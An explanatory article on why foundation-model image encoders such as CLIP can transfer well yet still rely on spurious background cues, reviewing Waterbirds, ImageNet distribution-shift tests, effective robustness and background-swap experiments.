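# Why foundation model representations that transfer well can still rely on spurious correlations

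## Representations, transfer and spurious correlations

Developers pre-train a foundation model on broad data and then reuse it for many tasks. In *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) treat this general purpose as the defining trait of these models and count robust behaviour under changed conditions as part of reliability. The best-known families of image foundation models are OpenAI's CLIP, Google's SigLIP and Meta's DINO. OpenAI introduced CLIP in 2021, and the name now also covers later models trained the same way. People use these models to sort photographs, search image collections and analyse medical scans, often without training a new network for each task.

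In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between an input property and the label that holds in the training data but does not define the label. For example, most photographs of ducks contain water, so a classifier that responds to water will label most ducks correctly but fail on a duck crossing a lawn. In addition to backgrounds, *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists image textures, infrequent words in text and clinical heuristics in medical data as sources of such correlations. It describes the usual symptom as high average accuracy with unacceptably low accuracy for particular subgroups.

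### Encoders and embeddings

The encoder is the part of a model that turns an image or text into a list of numbers, usually several hundred to a few thousand, called its embedding or representation. Training sets these numbers, and nobody assigns a meaning to each one. In a good encoder, images with similar content have similar embeddings. The embedding of a gull over the sea can carry information about the gull, the sea, the light and the camera angle.

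CLIP learns from images paired with their captions, while DINO learns from images alone. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. A training batch of N images and N captions has N² possible pairings, but only N are real. Contrastive pre-training adjusts both encoders so that the embeddings of real pairs move closer together and those of the other N² − N pairs move apart.

### Three ways to use an encoder

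Zero-shot classification needs no training on the task. The user writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird", and the text encoder turns each description into an embedding. The image encoder does the same for the photograph. The prediction is the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding. For two embeddings u and v, this is

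cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

the product of the two lists, entry by entry and summed, divided by the lengths of the two vectors. It runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Because the method needs a text encoder, it is not available for an image-only model like DINO unless someone adds one.

A linear probe is a linear classifier fitted to the embeddings that a frozen encoder produces for labelled images. For each class, the classifier learns one weight per number in the embedding, plus a constant, and it predicts the class with the highest weighted sum. With two classes and embeddings of 768 numbers, it learns 1,538 values. Zero-shot classification also uses a linear classifier once all embeddings are scaled to the same length, but its weights come from the class descriptions instead of labelled images.

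Fine-tuning continues to train the encoder on data for the task, usually together with a new classifier on top. Because it updates the encoder's weights, which may number in the hundreds of millions, it can change what the embedding contains, whereas a probe can only use what is already there.

Transfer means reusing what a model learned in pre-training on a new task. Developers commonly measure it by fitting linear probes on a range of datasets and averaging the accuracies.

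### Core and spurious features

The data a model receives in use often differs from the data its developers worked with, which is called a distribution shift. The cameras may be different, or the animals may appear in unfamiliar places. Whether the shift does harm depends on which features the classifier uses.

*DDB* (2025) distinguishes core features, which causally determine the correct label, from spurious features, which correlate with the label mainly because of peculiarities of the dataset. Its example is CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs that researchers use to train classifiers of hair colour. Hair colour is the core feature, and gender is spurious because most of the blond people in the photographs are women. But CelebA also records gender for each photograph, so another researcher could use the same photographs with gender as the label, and hair colour would become the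 spurious feature.

This dependence on the task is easy to overlook, partly because "spurious" has a stricter meaning in statistics, where it describes a correlation that is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 machine-learning papers in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* and found that only 12 used this causal definition. In 126 papers, a correlation was considered spurious because it fails to generalise to new data, and in 104 because it is irrelevant to the task, with some papers giving several reasons. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness "is rarely a property of the data itself" and more often reflects what the developer or user wants from the model. They also point out that a non-causal correlation can be stable and useful. The moon's phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so a model could predict tides fairly well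 from moonlight.

Water in a photograph is likewise noise when the task is to recognise a bird wherever it stands, but signal when the task is to identify the habitat. Shi, Norton and colleagues (2025), in *Habitat Classification from Ground-Level Imagery Using Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks to assign 5,598 photographs from a survey of the British countryside to 18 habitat types, which fall under headings such as wetland, woodland and grassland. The surveyors had placed plot markers in the foreground so that they could find the spot again, but these are a distraction for the networks' task, which is to classify the scenery behind them.

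An encoder that discarded the scenery would be useless to these ecologists. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020) make the general point in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, noting that a representation that ignores the time of day can't be used to predict it. They also built a toy dataset in which a handwritten digit moves across a background photograph, with separate tasks for identifying the digit, its position and the background. When they trained an encoder to keep only the digit, a linear classifier on top of it identified the background hardly better than chance. An encoder trained to keep only the background did just as poorly on digits. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) make the same point about colour in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*. An encoder can safely ignore colour for some tasks, but not for telling red cars from yellow ones.

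The developers of a general-purpose encoder do not know which tasks its users will bring, so they have good reason to let it keep information about backgrounds, such as the presence of water. Finding this information in an embedding therefore does not prove that the encoder is defective. The information causes harm when a classifier uses it for a task in which the background should not count.

### Waterbirds

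Much of the research on this problem uses Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* to control how often bird and background match. They began with CUB, a collection of bird photographs in which the outline of every bird is marked pixel by pixel. They labelled seabirds, such as gulls and albatrosses, and waterfowl, such as mallards and grebes, as "waterbird" and all other species as "landbird". They then cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a water background (ocean or natural lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest).

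In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear against the matching background, land or water. In the test set, Sagawa and colleagues split each class evenly between the two backgrounds. Landbirds make up 77% of the training images and 78% of the test images, so the main change is in how birds are paired with backgrounds. Researchers call this an in-support shift because only the frequency of familiar combinations changes. An out-of-support shift, by contrast, introduces inputs that could not reasonably have come from the original data.

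A group is the set of all examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature, so two kinds of bird and two kinds of scene make four groups. The table uses image counts from *ExMap* (2024) to show how a classifier would perform if it ignored the bird and answered "waterbird" for every water scene and "landbird" for every land scene.

| Group | Training images | Test images | Answer from background alone | Accuracy |
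|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | landbird | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | waterbird | 0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | landbird | 0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | waterbird | 100% |
| All images | 4,795 | 5,794 | | 95% in training, 50% in test |

On data like the training set this classifier is right 4,555 times out of 4,795, or 95% of the time, without any ability to recognise a bird. It is also wrong about every landbird on water and every waterbird on land. Average accuracy conceals this because it weights each group by its size:

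average accuracy = Σ p(g) × accuracy(g),

where p(g) is the share of images that belong to group g. The two groups on which the classifier fails make up only 5% of the training data. Worst-group accuracy drops the weights and takes the lowest of the four figures, here 0%. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, trace the problem back to training itself. The standard procedure minimises the average loss over all examples and takes no account of the spurious attribute, so a classifier will favour that attribute whenever it is strongly tied to the label and easier to learn.

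Sagawa and colleagues calculate average test accuracy by weighting the four group accuracies by the groups' shares of the training data. The background-only classifier would therefore have an average test accuracy of 95%, although its plain average over the balanced test set would be 50%. Low worst-group accuracy does not identify the cause of the errors. A classifier that always answered "landbird" would also score 0% on its worst group, but it would fail on both groups of waterbirds, whatever the background. Reliance on the background shows up as failure in the two groups where bird and background disagree.

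Sagawa and colleagues balanced the test set because small groups give imprecise accuracy estimates. If the test set had kept the training proportions, it would contain about 68 waterbirds on land, and a single image would shift that group's accuracy by 1.5 percentage points.

*MaskTune* (2022) reports that some of the dataset's background scenes already contained birds, so a picture labelled "landbird" may also show a waterbird. It also reports that some landbirds are labelled as waterbirds because of similar species names. A species list in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) still marks the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee as water birds. All three names contain the letters "tern", which suggests that the error came from a careless text search for terns. Such errors do the most damage in the smallest groups.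 A mislabelled meadowlark pasted onto a forest counts as a waterbird on land, so a classifier that recognises it correctly is marked wrong in the group that is supposed to reveal reliance on the background.

### From the embedding to the decision

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers. The first, b, is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The second, s, is +1 for a water scene and −1 for a land scene. A linear classifier takes a weighted sum of b and s and predicts "waterbird" if the sum is positive.

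The rule 0.6b + 0.8s correctly classifies a waterbird on water, which scores 1.4, and a landbird on land, which scores −1.4. But it classifies a waterbird on land as a landbird, because the score is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and a landbird on water as a waterbird, because the score is +0.2. Although this rule gives substantial weight to the bird, its answers are identical to those of the background-only classifier in the table. Swapping the two weights gives the rule 0.8b + 0.6s, which classifies all four groups correctly. Both rules use the same embedding, which contains everything needed to identify the bird.

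Real embeddings are messier than this example because a feature is spread over many numbers, its strength varies from image to image, and the bird may be small or half hidden. But the example separates two questions that the phrase "the representation relies on a spurious correlation" conflates: what the encoder puts into the embedding, and what the classifier does with it. *HSFM* (2026) takes the view that failures under spurious correlations often come from the decision rule applied to the features, and less from a complete lack of useful information in them.

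### The puzzle

Transfer performance is measured as an average over many tasks, and within each task over many images. Reliance on a cue shows only in images where the cue suggests the wrong class, and these are rare in ordinary photographs. If a probe used the background in one of 25 datasets, and this caused errors on 5% of the images there, the overall average would fall by 0.2 percentage points. In other datasets, where the task is to name scenes or habitats, the same background information would raise the score. An encoder can therefore rank among the best on every published average and still produce a classifier that mistakes a duck on a lawn for a landbird.

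It is harder to explain why large pre-trained models also do better than older ones on sketches, paintings and new photo collections. They do better even when measured by effective robustness, which counts only the accuracy on shifted data beyond what a model's accuracy on the original data predicts. Recognising a pencil drawing of a duck with no pond in it suggests that a model has learned what a duck looks like, but it doesn't show that the model has stopped using ponds as a cue.

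## What the robustness gains of large pre-trained models measure

Most of the evidence that large pre-trained models are robust comes from tests based on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes of animals and objects. For years, developers trained most image classifiers on its 1.28 million training images. Researchers have since built new test sets that keep ImageNet's classes but change the pictures, so a classifier can be tested on them without further training. The drop in accuracy from the original test set to a new one measures how much the change in pictures hurts the classifier's performance.

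### Accuracy on the line

The mildest of these tests is ImageNet-V2, whose makers repeated the procedure behind the original test set and got slightly different photographs. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that people do about equally well on both sets, but most classifiers trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on the new one.

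This loss is regular. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave et al., 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. For the 78 models trained in the standard way, accuracy on the original photographs predicted accuracy on ImageNet-V2 almost perfectly, with an r² that rounds to 1.00. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) tested more than 3,000 models and found the same linear relationship in satellite images from later years and wildlife photographs from unfamiliar cameras. On several of these shifts, older methods such as nearest-neighbour classification fell on the same line as neural networks. Changing a model's size, training it for longer or giving it more images of the same kind only moved it along that line.

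The line is straight only after accuracy is rescaled, because accuracy cannot go below 0% or above 100%. Miller and colleagues use the probit transform Φ⁻¹, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The probit transform maps 50% accuracy to 0, about 84% to 1 and about 98% to 2. Taori and colleagues use the similar logit transform, log(p/(1 − p)).

Miller and colleagues also show how such a line can arise in a simplified setting. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let each input be a list of d numbers that scatter around yμ with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ then has the accuracy

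acc = Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)).

Now suppose that the shift multiplies μ by α, adds a step Δ in a random direction and multiplies the scatter by γ. The accuracy becomes

acc′ = Φ((αθ·μ + θ·Δ) / (γσ‖θ‖)).

When d is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed θ, so the term θ·Δ is close to zero. This leaves Φ⁻¹(acc′) ≈ (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(acc), which is the same straight line for every linear classifier. This result depends on θ carrying no information about Δ. Pre-training on other data can violate this condition and lift a model above the line. For example, a model pre-trained on many sketches has an advantage on a test set of sketches.

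Under some shifts, models' accuracies on the original and shifted data show no linear correlation. Miller and colleagues trained models to detect tumours in tissue slides and tested them on slides from a new hospital. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new ones. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that noisy training data combined with irrelevant or spurious features can reverse the correlation, so that the models most accurate on the original data are the least accurate after the shift.

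### Effective robustness

Since a more accurate model usually does better on the shifted test as well, a high score there is no proof of special robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore calculate effective robustness relative to the line:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the original test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β is the baseline fitted to standard models.

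As an example with invented numbers, suppose the baseline is Φ⁻¹(acc₂) = 0.9 × Φ⁻¹(acc₁) − 0.5. A model with 76% accuracy on the original test has a probit value of 0.706, so the baseline predicts 0.9 × 0.706 − 0.5 = 0.135 on the shifted test, which converts to 55.4%. If the model scores 65%, its effective robustness is 9.6 percentage points. A second model scores 85% on the original test and 66.7% on the shifted one. Its shifted accuracy is higher than the first model's, but its effective robustness is zero because the baseline predicts 66.7%.

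A training technique can also raise ρ while making the model worse on both tests. To catch this, Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted test from applying the technique. On one test of video frames, models trained to resist tiny, deliberately harmful pixel changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points.

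In 2020, training on more varied data was the only technique that helped on several natural shifts, but the gains were small and uneven. Two models trained on the same collection of 300 million Google images had effective robustness of 1.1 and −0.2 points on ImageNet-V2.

### CLIP's results in 2021

CLIP's gains were far larger. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared CLIP's zero-shot classifier with a ResNet-101, a standard network trained on ImageNet. Both scored 76.2% on the original ImageNet test, so ImageNet accuracy cannot explain their differences on the other tests.

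| Test set | What it changes | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, collected in nearly the same way | 64.3% | 70.1% | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% | +35.0 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 classes | 37.7% | 88.9% | +51.2 |
| ObjectNet | Objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints | 32.6% | 72.3% | +39.7 |
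| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified | 2.7% | 77.1% | +74.4 |

The biggest difference, on ImageNet-A, is the least informative because that test set contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and the ResNet-101 is a deeper version of the same network. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than a ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A, while for stronger models each extra point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. The other four test sets do not put the ResNet-101 at this disadvantage.

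In its announcement *CLIP*, OpenAI conjectured that models trained on a benchmark "cheat", like a student who studies only past exam papers. Radford and colleagues examined this by fitting a linear classifier to CLIP's embeddings of the ImageNet training images. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4% on ImageNet and by 5.8 points on ImageNet-V2, but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch. Most of the effective robustness disappeared even though the encoder had not changed, so these scores depend on the classifier as well as the representation.

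Radford and colleagues asked whether the extra ImageNet accuracy came from spurious correlations but had no confident answer. They expected a zero-shot model to be less able to exploit patterns peculiar to ImageNet, since it never trains on ImageNet's labels. They added in a footnote that it can still exploit spurious correlations that the pre-training data and the test data share. Ducks sit on water in both web photographs and ImageNet, so a zero-shot classifier could use the water without losing accuracy on either.

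The gains also did not extend to every kind of change. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that CLIP was no more robust than standard models on ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, simulated weather and compression damage to ImageNet photographs.

### Varying the data, the captions and the loss

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once. It was trained on 400 million images from across the web, with a contrastive loss and captions instead of class labels, and it used text prompts at test time. Fang and colleagues tried to determine which of these differences caused its robustness gains.

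To isolate the effect of the captions, they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from the photo site Flickr, the source of much of ImageNet. They called this dataset ImageNet-Captions. They then trained one model on the images and texts using CLIP's method, and another with the same image encoder on the same images with ordinary class labels. Both models showed roughly the same relation between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted tests, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) likewise finds no effective robustness in CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions, and reports that they typically lose more than half of their ImageNet accuracy on the shifted tests.

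Fang and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping varied images and dropping nearly all of the language. They started from an encoder pre-trained on about 15 million Flickr photographs without captions, then trained a classifier on the 11% of photographs whose text contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. The classifier reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted tests. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two had similar effective robustness.

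The remaining candidate causes did not explain the gains any better. Contrastive methods trained on ImageNet alone showed little or no effective robustness. In more than a hundred experiments with different prompts, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell, an effect that mixing in random guesses would also produce. The number of images was already an unlikely cause, because earlier work had shown that training on a random subset lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness. Fang and colleagues conclude that the choice of training images is the main cause.

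One weakness is that the models trained on ImageNet-Captions with the original text reached at most 31.5% on ImageNet, far below OpenAI's CLIP, so the comparison depends on the same line fitting over a wide range of accuracies. The experiments also do not show which property of the images matters. Web photographs may be more varied than ImageNet's, or the web may contain so many sketches and paintings that a test made of them is no longer new to the model.

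### Sketches in the training data

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, began with the simplest version of this suspicion, that CLIP had seen the test images or close copies of them. They studied LAION-400M, a public collection of web images and captions that developers use to train open versions of CLIP. It contains near duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet's training set contains near duplicates of 0.04% of them.

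They measured the similarity of two images by the cosine between their CLIP embeddings. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that image was. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images and left web data that was no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is. They then trained a new CLIP model from scratch on the remaining images.

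Removing the training images that most closely matched the test images lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. A standard ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score roughly 14%, so close matches account for only about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point advantage. But the procedure removed only the nearest matches. For a test sketch of a dog, it removed similar dog sketches but left sketches of cats and chairs in the training data.

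A later study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), removed the whole style of renditions from the training data. The researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural photographs, renditions or ambiguous cases, and used most of them to train classifiers to sort the rest of LAION. They cautiously estimated that renditions make up at least 7.9% of a de-duplicated version of LAION, or about 16 million images, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. The web data from the 2023 experiment was still at least 6.4% renditions after its most thorough pruning.

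Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP on 57 million images that their classifier had marked as natural with high confidence. This model did much worse on sketches, paintings and clip art. They conclude that training on web data creates "the illusion" of generalising to new styles, when much of the performance comes from those styles being included in the training data. The two studies are compatible, because CLIP benefits greatly from training on sketches even when none of them is a near copy of the test sketch.

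Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, measured how well training on other styles makes up for a style missing from the training data. They trained CLIP models on datasets of comparable size, mostly natural photographs, and varied which drawings and paintings they included. They then tested all the models on classifying sketches from the same set of classes.

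| Images added to the natural photographs | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| Other styles, such as clip art and paintings, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| Other styles and sketches of some other classes in the test's answer list | 28.1% |
| Other styles and sketches of classes outside the answer list | 36.9% |
| Other styles and sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3% |

Other styles alone provide a little over two fifths of the gain from 19.5% to 44.3%. Varied data therefore teaches the model something about objects that carries over to a style it has never seen. But even the most varied training mixtures failed on very rough drawings from the game Quick, Draw!.

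Accuracy dropped from 30.1% to 28.1% even though the lower-scoring model had seen more sketches. Kempf and colleagues suggest that it had learned a shortcut. If the training sketches show only certain classes, the sketch style becomes evidence for those classes, and the model will favour them when given a sketch of something else. They tested this by replacing these sketches with sketches of classes that were not possible answers, which raised accuracy to 36.9%. Data of this kind normally improves robustness, but here it had also introduced a spurious correlation.

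Their results also qualify the conclusion about captions. Ordinary classifiers also became more robust with more varied styles, but CLIP models were consistently more robust. The images may be the main reason for CLIP's robustness, but not the only one.

### LAION-C

If web data already contains the test styles, a fair test needs images that are rare even on the web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that ImageNet-C no longer meets this condition, because blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures are common online. They designed six artificial distortions, each at five strengths, and applied them to ImageNet photographs grouped into 16 broad classes such as bird, boat and chair. The full set has more than 130,000 images.

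Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, most of them trained at least partly on ImageNet, and two general-purpose multimodal models. For comparison, 19 people classified distorted images in a darkened laboratory. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The table gives the highest accuracy among the 18 models with scores listed by distortion, and the highest human accuracy, both averaged over the five distortion strengths. Guessing would give about 6%.

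| Distortion | What it does to the photograph | Best model | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | 53.6% | 58.0% |
| Glitched | Shifts regions sideways and separates the colours | 78.2% | 78.7% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image in short coloured strokes | 58.2% | 55.3% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers it with up to 1,000 circles, squares and stars | 81.0% | 40.4% |
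| Stickers | Covers it with up to 1,200 small patches of other photographs | 53.4% | 35.7% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of the squares in a grid | 98.6% | 63.4% |

The best single model, an EVA model, averaged 67.5% over all six distortions. The best human scores averaged 55.2%, and the typical participant scored 47.0%. The multimodal models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both now long superseded, scored 54.1% and 50.2% on a subset of the images. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%. A few years earlier, people had far outperformed the best models on distorted images.

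This is strong evidence that large models cope with kinds of damage they are unlikely to have seen before, but weaker evidence that they recognise the object. The stickers hide about 66% of the object at the lowest strength and 92% at the highest, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models score well partly by using the parts of the background that remain visible. They did not test this by removing the background. They found that the models' mistakes overlapped only modestly with people's, which suggests that models and people rely on different cues.

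### Context in the shifted tests

None of these tests systematically places an object in front of a background typical of another class. ImageNet-V2 repeats ImageNet's collection procedure, so its ducks should be about as likely to sit on water as the ducks in ImageNet. LAION-C distorts the duck and the pond together. A painting in ImageNet-R may well show the pond too, and many sketches have no background.

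An empty background removes a misleading cue, which makes the task easier for a classifier that depends on context. The rule 0.6b + 0.8s from the earlier two-number example misclassifies every bird on the wrong background. For a sketch on blank paper, s is 0 and the score is 0.6b, so the rule classifies every bird correctly. An encoder that learned to extract b from pencil lines as well as from photographs would raise this classifier's accuracy on sketches from chance to 100%, but the classifier would still label a duck on a lawn a landbird.

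Of the five ImageNet tests, ObjectNet comes closest to testing whether a model relies on context, and CLIP's 39.7-point lead there is the best sign among them that it depends less on the usual surroundings. But ObjectNet changes the background, rotation and viewpoint together, so the lead could come from any of them. A random background also may not suggest a particular wrong answer, the way a forest behind a waterbird suggests a landbird.

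Gains on one test also do not guarantee gains on another. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) studied 55 pre-trained models fine-tuned on ImageNet. Some had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch, but none had more than 1.8 points on ImageNet-V2. Measuring reliance on the background requires images that differ only in their background.

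## Experiments that swap or mask the background

There are almost no pairs of photographs that show the same duck in the same pose, first on a pond and then on a lawn, so researchers have to approximate them. Some compare real photographs of the same species in different places. Others edit the photographs by pasting the object onto a new background or covering the old one.

### Animals in new places

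Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. Each camera's background barely changes, and no photographer chooses the scene. They selected 57,868 images from 20 sites in the American Southwest, with labels for 15 kinds of animal. They then fine-tuned a network pre-trained on ImageNet using pictures from ten of the sites, and tested it on pictures taken on other days at those sites and on pictures from nine new sites.

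The network misclassified 19.1% of the animals at familiar sites and 41.0% at new ones. The overall mix of species was similar, so it probably does not explain the difference. Cropping each picture to a box around the animal reduced the error rates to 8.1% and 19.6%, but the rate at new sites was still more than twice as high. Some background remains inside the box, and the sites also differ in lighting, camera type and viewing angle. The experiment therefore shows that recognition depended on the site, but not how much of that dependence was due to the background.

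That network is long outdated, but newer models also have trouble with new places. *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) reports results for CLIP with an adapter, a small set of extra layers trained for the task. After training on African camera-trap pictures, the model was 84.8% accurate on African pictures but only 16.2% on the American ones from Beery and colleagues' collection. Because the species differ as well as the scenery, this drop is even weaker evidence about the effect of backgrounds alone.

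### ImageNet-9

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) created a more controlled test by editing ImageNet photographs. They sorted the photographs into nine broad classes (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), with 450 test images in each. They cut out the objects with a standard image-editing algorithm and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs.

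In the version called mixed-same, the new background comes from another photograph of the same class, so a bird lands in another bird's surroundings. In mixed-rand, it comes from a randomly chosen class, so the bird may land on a road from a photograph of a car. The background then provides no information about the correct label. The background gap is the difference between the two scores:

background gap = accuracy on mixed-same − accuracy on mixed-rand.

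Comparing mixed-rand with the original photographs would be misleading, because cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background that can confuse a classifier whatever the new background shows. Both mixed versions have these flaws, so the subtraction largely cancels their effect.

Xiao and colleagues also measured how well a classifier does without the object. They covered the object's bounding box, the rectangle around it, with repeated strips of the surrounding background. Guessing at random among the nine classes would give 11% accuracy. The table shows the results for two networks with the same architecture, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on images from those nine classes.

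| Test images | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | ResNet-50 trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Mixed-same | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Mixed-rand | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background gap (points) | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Background alone | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The first network loses 19.9 points between the original photographs and mixed-rand, but it already loses 13.9 of those points on mixed-same, where the background still fits the class. Without the mixed-same control, the experiment would have greatly overstated the network's reliance on backgrounds.

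The two networks are equally accurate on the original photographs, but one's background gap is more than twice the other's. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain this. Training on finer classes narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more images of the same classes made no noticeable difference. Across all the networks they tested, the gap was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points after training on the nine classes.

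Random backgrounds also mislead classifiers less than the worst backgrounds do. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a classifier predict the background's class instead of the object's. A single background from an insect photograph made a ResNet-50 classify up to 52% of the other objects as insects.

More accurate ImageNet models were better at classifying images from the background alone, but they also tended to have smaller background gaps. A model can therefore get better at extracting information from the background while depending on it less.

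### Salient ImageNet

Swapping backgrounds does not show which part of the surroundings a model uses, and some spurious cues are separate objects, such as the fingers in pictures of sticking plasters. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) introduced a way to find such cues without guessing them in advance.

Salient ImageNet used a ResNet-50 trained to resist small pixel changes designed to cause errors, because individual neurons in such networks often respond to things that people can recognise. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, the paper selected the five neurons that contributed most to the class score, measured as a neuron's average activation multiplied by its weight in the final layer. Crowd workers viewed the five images that activated each neuron most strongly, with heatmaps of the relevant regions, and judged whether the neuron responded to the main object, a separate object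 or the background.

The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 neurons to be spurious. Singla and Feizi used the neurons' heatmaps as masks for 52,521 images to add random noise to one region at a time. If a model does not use a region, noise there should have little effect on its accuracy. For the class "drake", a male duck, noise on any of the spurious regions lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40 percentage points, while noise on any of the duck's own features lowered it by less than 5.

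*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the masks to all 1,000 classes and also tested CLIP. For pictures of loggerhead turtles, adding noise to one background feature reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 96.9% to 23.1%, and that of a CLIP model, ViT-B/32, from 84.6% to 30.8%. CLIP lost less accuracy than ResNet-50 on the turtles but more on mountain tents, where it fell from 87.7% to 12.3% and ResNet-50 fell from 96.9% to 49.2%.

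These drops do not measure reliance on the background alone. A spurious mask can overlap the object, and some models tolerate noise better than others wherever it falls. Singla and colleagues therefore devised a score that compares noise outside the object with noise on it. Let a_out be the accuracy with noise outside the object, a_on the accuracy with noise on the object, and ā the average of the two. Their relative core sensitivity is

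RCS = (a_out − a_on) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā)).

The denominator is the largest difference possible for a given ā. A high score means noise on the object lowers accuracy much more than noise around it, as one would expect of a model that relies on the object. For the CLIP model, a_out was 65.4% and a_on was 55.8%, which gives a score of 0.12, the lowest of the 42 models tested. ResNet-50 scored 0.46, and three DINO models with linear classifiers scored 0.33 to 0.34.

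Part of CLIP's low score comes from its architecture, since vision transformers generally scored lower than convolutional networks such as ResNet-50. But a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 encoder also scored only 0.28. The comparison is also weakened because the test pictures come from ImageNet's training set. The ImageNet models had already been trained on these pictures and their labels, while CLIP classified them zero-shot.

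### Zero-shot results on Waterbirds

A classifier trained on Waterbirds can learn the link between bird and background from its training images, but a zero-shot classifier is not trained on those images. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) tested two widely used encoders zero-shot before applying their own method for making encoders ignore backgrounds.

| Zero-shot model | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
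|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, trained on LAION images | 74.5% | 51.3% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | 72.4% | 50.9% |

Guessing between two possible answers would give 50%, so both models are close to chance on their worst group. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, report better results for an older kind of model, a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, which scores 91.6% on average and 70.8% on the worst group. That training provided thousands of labelled birds, but it also exposed the network to the dataset's spurious correlation.

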